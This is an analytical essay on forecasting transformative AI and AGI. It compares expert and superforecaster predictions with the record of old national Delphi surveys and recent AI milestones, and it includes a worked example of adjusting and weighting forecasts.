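Forecasts of transformative AI rely on specialists' judgement, as the old Delphi forecasts did. AI researchers can also extend trends in computing power and test scores, whereas the experts who forecast when a treatment against metastasis would arrive had no similar trends to extend. But these trends are a better guide to next year's test scores than to when transformative AI will arrive.

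Some of the people who forecast advanced AI also stand to profit from it. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, saw a more than 60 per cent chance that an AI model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Anthropic was then preparing to sell shares to the public, and a company gains if investors expect its product to be very powerful soon. But a month later Clark argued for ways to slow AI development, which most investors would not welcome. A financial motive is also a better reason to doubt public statements than to doubt anonymous survey answers.

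The surge of attention to AI also has precedents, and it may help explain why researchers brought their forecast date for human-level AI forward by 13 years. But AI has since met some milestones much earlier than they expected, so at least part of the revision was justified.

### From working AI to a changed economy

AI must come into wide use before it can transform society, and cost, law and custom kept many of the old survey topics from getting that far. *AI as Normal Technology* divides the process into stages much like those of a Delphi survey. Researchers develop a method, such as a language model, and companies turn it into a product, such as a code editor. Early users then make simple apps with it. People change how they do things only in the last stage, adaptation.

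Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, both of Princeton University, expect the economic transformation to take decades, according to *Lab vs. Life*. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they extend the argument to AI that improves itself. They argue that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, and that many of the limits on its power lie outside the AI system.

A survey of more than 5,000 executives, cited in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), gives some support to this view. Nine in ten reported no effect of AI on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent over the next three years, or about half a per cent a year, which is too little to transform an economy quickly.

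Individual workers report much larger gains. The 349 technical workers METR (2026) surveyed in early 2026 estimated that AI made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. Technical workers are among the people AI helps most, so their gains can be large while the average firm's are small. The economist Daron Acemoglu, quoted by Fortune, says firms have to reorganise, invest and train their staff before a new technology makes them more productive. He expects AI to make only 4.6 per cent of tasks in the American economy more efficient, an estimate that depends heavily on how capable AI becomes.

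The best objection is that software such as ChatGPT spreads faster than the railways and power stations in the old surveys. The executives' answers also cover years when AI was much weaker, and economic output leaves out most of what people gain from a free chatbot. New companies also might not have to wait for old ones to reorganise. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which Clark wrote with Marina Favaro, describes companies of 100 people that can increasingly do the work of 1,000. If such companies become common, they could take customers from firms that change slowly.

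Yet Anthropic itself expects AI's wide effects to lag behind its abilities. Even AI that designs its own successors would have to wait decades to learn what a drug does over decades of use, and it could not hold elections earlier than a constitution allows. A law firm can adopt a new program in a week, but hospitals, houses and roads change more slowly. The old record in transport and energy is still relevant to that part of the economy.

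### Computing power and money

In Korea's first survey, experts attributed 29 per cent of the obstacles to shortages of money, staff and facilities. Leading AI companies have had far more of all three. Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates that the computing power used to train leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, and that the companies' staff doubled or tripled each year between 2023 and 2025. Even fourfold annual growth multiplies computing power about a millionfold in ten years. Few topics in the old surveys had resources growing this fast, so their delays may exaggerate how long AI will take to gain new abilities.

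Such growth can't continue for long, though. The stock of AI chips has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, and five more years at that rate would multiply it by nearly 400. Electricity, capital or the size of the economy would probably limit it before then. Local opposition is already limiting it in places, and at least 20 American data-centre projects were cancelled in the first three months of 2026. If growth slows before transformative AI arrives, forecasts that assumed it would continue could turn out too early, even if the trend had predicted test scores well until then.

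### AI's part in AI research

No technology in the old surveys could help much with its own development, whereas AI writes code and runs experiments for the people who build it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* and other reviews find that experts disagree about how much this matters. *When AI Builds AI*, by Newman, Khan and colleagues, describes a 2025 workshop where some participants expected AI to take over the whole research process and speed it up greatly, while others expected only better software tools.

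Early measurements of the speed-up were discouraging. In an experiment in the first half of 2025, METR (2026) found that experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer when they could use AI. In a second experiment, begun that August, ten of the original programmers took 18 per cent less time with AI and 47 new ones took 4 per cent less. Both of these later results are compatible with no effect. But between 30 and 50 per cent of the programmers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. The experiment therefore missed many of the tasks where AI helps most, and METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger.

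Anthropic reports much bigger gains inside the company. By May 2026, its model Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code added to the company's products and systems. In March, 130 of its research staff estimated how much AI increased their output, and the median answer was about fourfold. Anthropic suspects the true figure is somewhat lower, because programmers tend to overestimate such gains.

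Speeding up one part of the work also has a limited effect on the whole (Amdahl's law). If writing code takes half of a project's time and AI makes it four times faster, the whole project gets only 1.6 times faster. Even if writing code took no time, the project would be only twice as fast. Anthropic has found that checking code has become a bottleneck as AI writes more of it.

AI is much better at carrying out research than at choosing what to do next. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude tries to speed up a program that trains a small AI model. Claude made the program about three times faster in May 2025 and about 52 times faster by April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster.

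In another test, Claude proposed a better next step 64 per cent of the time at 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn. It did so only about 20 per cent of the time at 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well. Another copy of Claude judged the answers, so these percentages are rough, but they suggest that human judgement still matters.

Evidence of faster research as a whole is weaker. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report, found no significant overall acceleration of AI research, although AI had automated some parts of it. Epoch AI, which combines many tests into one index of AI's abilities, found that the best score began to rise almost twice as fast in 2024, about when companies introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI reports that the best score has since risen in a straight line, by about 14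 points a year. If AI were making its own progress ever faster, the line should curve upwards. The change so far looks more like a one-time speed-up from a new method. Epoch AI also warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are hard to check.

Cunningham and colleagues calculated how much AI would have to help research for progress to accelerate without more staff or computing power. Better AI has to make research more productive, the research has to produce better algorithms, and those algorithms have to improve the next AI. The researchers estimated the strength of each step and multiplied the three numbers. Progress accelerates if the product is above 1.

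The estimates are 1 for the step from research to better algorithms and 6.5 for the step from algorithms to abilities. For the three numbers to multiply to more than 1, the remaining one must exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so each extra point on Epoch AI's index has to make research about 15 per cent more productive. Claude gained 16 points between February 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8 in 2026. If AI made no difference to productivity at the start and quadrupled it by the end, each point added about 9 per cent, which is less than the required 15, since 1.09 multiplied by itself 16 times is about 4.

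By this calculation AI's progress was not yet self-sustaining, especially since the fourfold estimate is probably too high. But 9 per cent is an average, and Cunningham and colleagues think that each new point has a larger effect than the last. If the whole gain had come with the last eight points, each would have added about 19 per cent, which is above the threshold.

Cunningham and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by METR in which experts gave a 20 per cent chance, and superforecasters 8 per cent, that the growth of effective computing power would triple by 2029. Effective computing power counts better algorithms as well as more chips. In a pilot study described in *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), forecasters gave an 18 per cent chance that six years of progress would be compressed into two, even if AI outperformed human researchers on month-long projects. Clark's 60 per cent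 is not directly comparable, because AI could do all the work of training its successor without doing it much faster than people.

Computers have long provided similar feedback by helping engineers design better computers, yet steady progress in industries from farming to semiconductors has required more and more research. AI's help in developing better AI is a good reason to expect its digital abilities to arrive sooner than the old record suggests, but a weaker reason to expect a sudden change in the whole economy. Cunningham and colleagues think a rapid acceleration is more likely to come first in narrow areas such as software and mathematics.

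### Which old topics each AI forecast resembles

In recent forecasts, experts underestimated AI's progress on tests and proofs but predicted driverless vehicles too early. The recent record therefore contradicts the old one for some kinds of AI forecast and agrees with it for others. The table compares four kinds of AI forecast with topics from the old surveys.

| AI forecast | Field | Horizon | Stage | Wording | Closest old topics |
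|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A digital ability, such as solving a stated mathematical problem | Computing | Mostly under 10 years | Developed | Clear if it names a task and a standard | Solar cell material above 20% efficiency; cloning of laboratory animals |
| A physical ability in ordinary use, such as driving trucks | Transport or construction | 12 to 17 years in 2023 | Practical use | Fairly clear, but "ordinary use" needs a threshold | Traffic control in large cities |
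| Human-level AI | Computing, but covering every kind of work | 24 years in 2023 | Developed | Vague about which people and which tasks | AI that mimics the thought process in the brain |
| Transformative AI | The whole economy | After 2040, by the expert panel's figures | Beyond wide use | Vague about how much change is enough | General use of cheap solar cells; balancing the Earth's heat budget |

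Digital abilities are least like the old survey topics that arrived later than forecast. They need no new roads or power stations, and AI can often practise them on a computer. But some still depend on a discovery, as cloning did, so even a clearly worded forecast can be wrong by many years in either direction.

The old transport record is a much better guide for physical abilities. A driverless truck, like a traffic control system, has to work alongside existing vehicles on public roads.

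Human-level AI is harder to classify. Forecasters pushed its date back for decades, as they did for a treatment against metastasis, but then moved it closer. Progress in computing suggests an early date, but human-level AI would also have to do work that AI can't easily practise or check. Judges could also disagree for years about whether it had arrived, as they could about AI that mimics thought.

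No topic in the old surveys closely matches transformative AI, because even topics about wide use cover only whether people use a technology, not whether it has changed their society. The topic on the Earth's heat budget is closest in scope. It was judged "partly realised", and a forecast of transformative AI could get the same unhelpful verdict if forecasters don't specify how much economic change would count.

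Experts may find it easier to date the steps toward transformative AI separately. *Forecasting Transformative AI* split it into five scenarios, and experts gave the narrower ones earlier dates with less uncertainty. They could date those without imagining AI that does its own research. But forecasters still have to combine the date when AI can do something with an estimate of how long people will take to use it, and the old record is more relevant to that estimate than to the date.

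### Forecasts that change the outcome

An expert who forecasts AI can also affect when it arrives. According to Cunningham and colleagues, leading AI companies fund their work largely with outside investment rather than revenue, so their budgets depend on what investors expect. A forecast of powerful AI by 2032 could come true partly because it attracted money for chips and researchers. Japan's forecast of the fax machine may have helped bring about its own success in a similar way.

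Forecasts can also delay what they predict. In June 2026 Anthropic warned that AI might soon be able to build its own successors. It said it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers did so too and everyone could verify it, though Fortune (2026) reported this as urging a pause across the industry. Companies in several countries would have to agree on when a pause should start and end, and training a model is far easier to hide than a missile silo. If governments solved these problems because they believed the forecast, the technology would arrive later than the forecast date.

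The old surveys had similar effects, but probably smaller ones. Japanese participants told Yoda they doubted their answers had much influence on policy, while forecasts of AI now reach investors, voters and heads of government within days. It is hard to say whether these forecasts speed up or delay AI overall, because the same forecast can attract money and provoke restrictions.

Forecasters can allow for political decisions by stating a condition, such as "if no major government restricts the training of AI". But someone who wants to know when transformative AI will arrive must then also estimate the chance of restrictions, and AI researchers have no special expertise in politics.

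## Adjusting and weighting an expert forecast: a worked example

In spring 2026 a panel of AI experts gave 2050 as its date for artificial general intelligence (AGI), assuming AGI arrives this century. Without that assumption, the panel's answers imply an even chance of AGI by about 2057. Correcting the forecast for the record of the old national surveys makes the date later, while correcting it for the record of recent AI forecasts makes it earlier. Weighting the two records equally gives an even chance by about 2051, with a much wider range than the panel's. Several assumptions behind this result affect it more than the choice between the two records.

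### What would count as AGI

The Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI sets a limit on cost. It also requires a system on sale to outperform nine in ten professionals, at their 2025 standard, on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The experts forecast when more than half of the panel would agree that such a system exists.

A forecast for 2050 therefore becomes the statement "by the end of 2050, more than half of the panel agrees that AGI exists under this definition". A vote is easy to check, but members could vote "no" for years because one occupation is hard to automate, or vote "yes" because they overlooked the word "every" in the definition.

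*Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* points out that the survey's report misinterpreted an earlier question to the same panel. The question asked what percentage of panellists would say in 2030 that AI progress had been "rapid", and the report treated this forecast of a vote share as the probability of rapid progress. Suppose an expert sees a 20 per cent chance of rapid progress, and expects 80 per cent of the panel to recognise it if it happens and 15 per cent to report it if it doesn't. The expected vote share is then 28 per cent (0.2 × 80 + 0.8 × 15), eight points above the expert's probability of rapid progress. The 2026 question about AGI avoids this problem because it asks for the probability of a majority.

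The definition covers an ability, not its effect on society, so any delay between the two has to be added separately.

### From four published numbers to a distribution

The panel gave AGI an 80 per cent chance of arriving before 2100. Assuming it does, they gave it a 25 per cent chance of arriving by 2039, 50 per cent by 2050 and 75 per cent by 2065. Multiplying these last three figures by 0.8 gives unconditional chances of 20, 40 and 60 per cent.

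| Year | Years after the survey | Chance that AGI has arrived |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 13 | 20% |
| 2050 | 24 | 40% |
| 2065 | 39 | 60% |
| 2100 | 74 | 80% |

A waiting time can't be less than zero but can be very long, so a lognormal curve, in which the logarithm of the wait follows the normal bell curve, is a natural choice. A lognormal curve with a median of 31 years and a standard deviation of 1 on the log scale reaches the four percentages after 13, 24, 40 and 72 years, which is very close to the table. The chance of AGI by year *y* is then

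P(by *y*) = Φ( ln((*y* − 2026) ÷ 31) ÷ 1 )

where Φ is the share of a normal bell curve below a given point. For 2050, ln(24 ÷ 31) is about −0.26, and Φ(−0.26) is 40 per cent, as it should be. The middle half of this distribution runs from 2042 to 2087.

The fit's weakness is that it combines separate medians, the 80 per cent and the dates, so the resulting curve may not match any expert's view.

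### Applying the national survey record

The basic correction is

adjusted date = survey year + stretch factor × horizon

Because past stretch factors varied a great deal, the correction needs a distribution of factors, which produces a distribution of dates.

The right horizon to use with the national surveys is 24 years. A Delphi forecast date leaves out respondents who answered "never", just as the panel's 2050 date leaves out the chance that AGI doesn't come this century. The surveys' track record already includes technologies that never arrived, so starting from 31 years instead would count that possibility twice.

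Nobody recorded the years in which the old topics came true, so we can't list their stretch factors. But 未来工学研究所 reported checks of the first five Japanese surveys made about 17 years after each one, and according to Yokoo the usual horizon was 15 to 20 years. A typical topic that was still unrealised at the check therefore had a stretch factor above about 1. On average across the five surveys, 19 per cent of topics had come fully true by then, 53 per cent partly and 28 per cent not at all. These shares account for censored forecasts correctly because the total includes the unrealised topics.

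The main difficulty is how to count the partly realised topics. A system that outperformed professionals in most occupations would not meet the panel's definition, but some old topics got a partial verdict only because their wording was vague. If we assume that half of the partly realised topics would have passed a precise test, the chance of a stretch factor of 1 or less is 19 + 26, or 45 per cent, which is then the chance of AGI by 2050.

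The later part of the distribution comes from the first survey, which judges checked after 18 years and again after 33. With half of the partial verdicts counted as successes, its success rate rose from 46 to 52 per cent. The second check corresponds to a stretch factor of about 1.9, so the chance of AGI rises by about six points, from 45 per cent by 2050 to 51 per cent by 2072. It passes 50 per cent at a factor of 1.7, in about 2067 (2026 + 1.7 × 24). For the years before 2050, the simplest assumption is that the chance rises evenly from zero.

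Judging by this record, AGI has a 45 per cent chance of arriving by 2050, slightly higher than the experts' 40 per cent. If it hasn't arrived by then, the experts' forecast needs a larger correction, because old topics that missed their dates often stayed unrealised for decades. The Institute for Future Engineering (未来工学研究所) found the same levelling off in its 2022 assessment, where about 70 per cent of topics had come at least partly true, even though most came from surveys that were already 21 to 25 years old.

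### Applying the recent AI record

Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers for dates without assuming that a milestone would ever be met, so the matching horizon for AGI is the panel's overall median of 31 years.

Nine milestones from the 2016 and 2023 surveys give a rough set of factors. Five have been met, with factors of about 0.1, 0.3, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9. Four have not clearly been met: proving theorems routinely, writing a machine-learning paper, wiring a house and driving a truck. Their factors so far are at least 0.14, 0.16, 0.18 and 0.9.

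The Kaplan–Meier method uses all nine milestones. After the first success, at 0.1, eight ninths of them are still to come. Three of the unmet milestones then drop out because their records are too short, which leaves five under observation. The successes at 0.3, 0.6 and 0.7 reduce the share still to come to 71, 53 and 36 per cent. The share first falls below half at 0.7, so that is the median factor. Leaving out the unmet milestones, or counting the theorems and the paper as met, would lower the median to 0.6.

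The range also needs widening. If the factors had a median of 0.7 and the same spread as the panel's forecast, 20 per cent of them would be 0.3 or less, but the Kaplan–Meier estimate is 29 per cent. Increasing the standard deviation on the log scale from 1 to 1.4 raises the expected share to 27 per cent. The record is too short to show how wide the other side of the distribution should be, so using 1.4 there too is an assumption.

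With these inputs the median is 2026 + 0.7 × 31, or about 2048, and the chance of AGI by 2050 is 53 per cent.

Nine milestones are a weak basis for a correction, especially since they were chosen partly because they are interesting. Most of the successes come from the same improvement in language models, and no milestone is nearly as demanding as "every occupation". Levermore (2023), who scored the 2016 survey, warns that accuracy on the nearer questions may be weak evidence of accuracy on the distant ones.

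The experts surveyed in 2026 had also seen much of the progress that made the older forecasts look slow. Their average estimate of AI's impact by 2040 rose from 7.86 to 8.06 on a ten-level scale between the panel's first survey, in summer 2025, and the 2026 survey. A factor of 0.7 may therefore correct a mistake that they had already partly corrected. If they had corrected it fully, the right factor would be 1, which gives a median of 2057 and a 43 per cent chance by 2050.

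### Mixing the two records

A weighted mixture adds the probabilities from the two records in proportion to how far one trusts each:

P(by *y*) = *w* × P(by *y*, national record) + (1 − *w*) × P(by *y*, AI record)

With equal weights, *w* is 0.5 and the chance of AGI by 2050 is 0.5 × 45 + 0.5 × 53, or 49 per cent.

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Panel's wait if AGI comes this century | 24 years | Published |
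| Panel's overall wait | 31 years | Curve fitted to published figures |
| Typical horizon of the old topics | About 17 years | Yokoo's range of 15 to 20 |
| Partial verdicts that would pass a precise test | Half | Assumption |
| Median factor in the AI record | 0.7 | Nine milestones, assumed to be typical |
| Spread of the AI factors (log scale) | 1.4 | Fitted to early successes, assumed for delays |
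| Weight on the national record | 50% | Assumption |

The next table changes the weight and the treatment of partial verdicts. The median dates assume that half of the partial verdicts count.

| Weight on national record | Median date | By 2050, no partial verdicts count | By 2050, half count | By 2050, all count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (AI record alone) | 2048 | 53% | 53% | 53% |
| 25% | 2049 | 44% | 51% | 58% |
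| 50% | 2051 | 36% | 49% | 62% |
| 75% | 2056 | 27% | 47% | 67% |
| 100% (national record alone) | 2067 | 19% | 45% | 72% |

If half of the partial verdicts count, the chance by 2050 is between 45 and 53 per cent, whichever record is used. The share of partial verdicts that count matters far more. With the national record alone, changing that share moves the chance from 19 to 72 per cent. The panel's definition is demanding, and probably fewer than half of the partial verdicts would pass such a test, so the lower figures deserve more attention than the higher ones.

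The median date is more sensitive to the weight because the national record's curve is so flat after 2050. The mixture reaches 50 per cent in 2051, earlier than the 2057 or 2058 given by averaging the two medians (2048 and 2067), because the AI record's probability keeps rising after 2050 while the national record's hardly changes.

With equal weights, the chance of AGI reaches 25 per cent by about 2037, five years earlier than in the panel's own distribution. The chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century is about 30 per cent, compared with 20 per cent in the panel's distribution. The 30 per cent figure requires extending the national record well beyond anything the judges have checked.

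### From the ability to its effect

This example assumes that AGI is equally likely to take 5, 10 or 20 years to transform the economy. The chance that the economy has been transformed by a given year is therefore the average of the chances that AGI arrived at least 5, 10 and 20 years earlier. For 2050, the chances that AGI arrives by 2045, 2040 and 2030 are 41, 32 and 9 per cent, which average about 27 per cent. The median date for the transformation is about 2065.

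For 2040 the calculation gives about 10 per cent, compared with the 35 per cent the experts gave when asked directly about impact. If they think AI can transform society before it meets the strict definition of AGI, the calculation starts from the wrong event. A reader who cares mainly about impact should also adjust the direct answer and treat the gap between the two results as part of the uncertainty.

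### Adding another forecast

Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, had a much earlier date. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reports that in February 2026 Metaculus users gave AGI a 25 per cent chance of arriving by 2029 and a 50 per cent chance by 2033. A lognormal curve through these two points gives an 84 per cent chance by 2050.

If this forecast gets a fifth of the weight and the equal mixture of the two records gets the other four-fifths, the chance by 2050 rises from 49 to 56 per cent and the median moves from 2051 to 2046. However, Metaculus defines AGI by four conditions of its own, so part of this shift may come from mixing forecasts of different events.

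The Metaculus record offers little help in choosing the weight. Prieto (2023) analysed a set of its AI forecasts with horizons from six months to more than six years, and only 69 of the 111 questions had a clear answer. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* reports that, in another set, forecasts that were too optimistic about progress tended to miss badly. The true value was more likely to fall below the forecasters' 10th percentile than between the 10th and the 50th. If the forecasts had the right width, it would fall between the 10th and the 50th four times as often as below the 10th. This is a reason to widen the Metaculus range, which would lower its 84 per cent.

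### How to weight the experts

The calculation so far takes the panel's medians as given and counts each expert equally. There are two ways to count experts equally, and they can give very different results. Suppose one expert is 90 per cent sure that AGI will arrive between 2030 and 2035, and another is equally sure of 2070 to 2090. Averaging the ends of their ranges gives 2050 to about 2062, a period that both consider unlikely. Averaging their probabilities instead gives each expert's range about half of the total probability.

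*Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) compared ways of combining expert forecasts, using 49 studies in which 530 experts answered 580 questions with known answers. In one study, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of raw minced beef had tested positive for salmonella. The correct number was 200. The average of the experts' median estimates was 533, while the median of their combined probability distribution was close to 200.

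Across all the studies, averaging the experts' medians produced errors 1.46 times as large as combining their probabilities with equal weights. A national Delphi and the AI panel both take the median of the experts' answers instead of the average. This limits the effect of a few extreme answers, so they probably lose less accuracy than averaging would. They still lose information, because a median of medians doesn't reflect how sure each expert was.

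Cooke's "classical model" goes further and weights experts by their scores. Each expert answers test questions from the same field with a low, a middle and a high value, chosen so that the truth should fall below the low value 5 per cent of the time, in each of the two middle intervals 45 per cent of the time, and above the high value 5 per cent of the time. The expert's accuracy score is the probability that someone whose ranges were right would miss these proportions by at least as much as the expert did. A second score rewards narrow ranges, and the weight depends on the product of the two. An expert therefore can't get a high weight with ranges that are uselessly wide or so narrow that they usually miss the truth.

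About three quarters of the 530 experts failed the accuracy test at the usual 5 per cent level. Cooke and colleagues checked whether the differences between experts were more than luck by shuffling the answers among the members of each panel 1,000 times. In 42 of the 49 studies, the real experts' average accuracy was higher than that of the typical shuffled panel. The researchers estimate that the differences could still be due to chance in about a fifth of the studies, where weighting the experts would add nothing.

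In 49 studies, the weights were set using 80 per cent of the questions and tested on the rest. Weighting experts by score did better than weighting them equally in 42 of the studies, on a combined measure of accuracy and narrowness. The gain came from narrower ranges, since accuracy alone was slightly worse.

The scores helped less with a single best estimate. Averaging medians gave errors 1.65 times as large as the score-weighted method, so the weighted method cut the error by about 39 per cent, not the 65 per cent the article reports. Most of this gain comes from combining probabilities instead of medians, since equal weights on probabilities gave errors only about 1.13 times as large as the best score weights (1.65 ÷ 1.46).

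A larger crowd may not help either. *Wisdom or Madness* (Cooke, 2025) examined 40 panels of at least ten experts and found that the average error didn't shrink as panels grew. A few experts made errors so large that they dominated any average, and choosing the panel member with the best accuracy score worked far better than averaging everyone's medians. *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts* (Cooke, 2026) uses simulated data to explain why averages of such errors may never converge. This problem applies less to dates than to quantities like the size of a volcanic eruption, where an expert can be wrong by a factor of a million.

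A simpler approach is to select people who have forecast well before. *Two directions for research on forecasting and decision* reports that the Good Judgment Project, which ran large geopolitical forecasting tournaments, did best when it picked the top performers, trained them to think in probabilities and put them in teams. Collins, in *Forecasting Platforms*, cites a 2014 study in which the project's teams beat intelligence analysts with access to classified information.

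This advantage hasn't carried over to AI. In the 2022 tournament on threats to humanity, superforecasters underestimated AI progress by more than the specialists did. Skill at forecasting geopolitical questions that resolve within a year or so seems to be a poor guide to skill at forecasting a fast-moving technology.

Both scoring and selection need questions whose answers are known, and no expert has a record of forecasting transformative AI. Experts could be tested on next year's benchmark scores instead, but those questions can miss their main disagreement. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, whose median date for AGI was around 2031, and Ege Erdil, who has argued that it is decades away. They disagree mainly about how well benchmark scores indicate progress towards AGI, so they could make identical forecasts of next year's scores and get the same weight.

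The choice of forecaster matters little for the 2026 forecast. The superforecasters on the panel also gave AGI an 80 per cent chance this century, with a median of 2047 instead of 2050. Equal weights on whole probability distributions are a sensible default for AGI, because they capture most of the measured gain and no one has proved their skill at this particular question.

### Common mistakes

The old stretch factors already include delays caused by hype, technical difficulty and slow adoption, so adding another five years for hype would correct for it twice.

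The same can happen with the range. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* finds that disagreement between experts and each expert's own uncertainty contribute about equally to the total variation in forecasts. If the panel's published range reflects only the experts' own uncertainty, adding an equal amount of variation for disagreement multiplies the standard deviation by the square root of 2, from 1 to 1.4. The correction based on past errors gave the same figure above, but those errors already include the effect of expert disagreement, so only one of the two corrections should be used. Pooling forecasts can also make the range too wide even without a correction. Diverse opinions can improve the average estimate while making the combined probabilities worse, according to Darden School of Business' *Too many expert opinions in the bunch*.

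Shifting every date by the same number of years is another mistake. Adjusting for the national record moves the AGI date by 17 years, from 2050 to 2067. The same panel expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks four times out of five by 2030. Adding 17 years would move that date to 2047, which seems too late because AI could already complete three-hour tasks with the same reliability in May 2026. Multiplying the four-year wait by 1.7 gives a more reasonable date of about 2033. Even that is probably too late, because forecasts about software tasks should be adjusted using the AI record, where waits were shorter than forecast.

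Finally, experts and superforecasters gave median dates only three years apart, but this agreement doesn't make the dates certain. Both groups follow the same news and see the same test results, so the second date adds little independent evidence. In the 40 panels that Cooke examined, agreement between experts didn't predict how well a panel did. Experts whose ranges succeeded and failed on the same questions as their colleagues' tended to be the most accurate members of accurate panels and the least accurate members of inaccurate ones. Nobody can yet tell whether the panels forecasting AGI are accurate.
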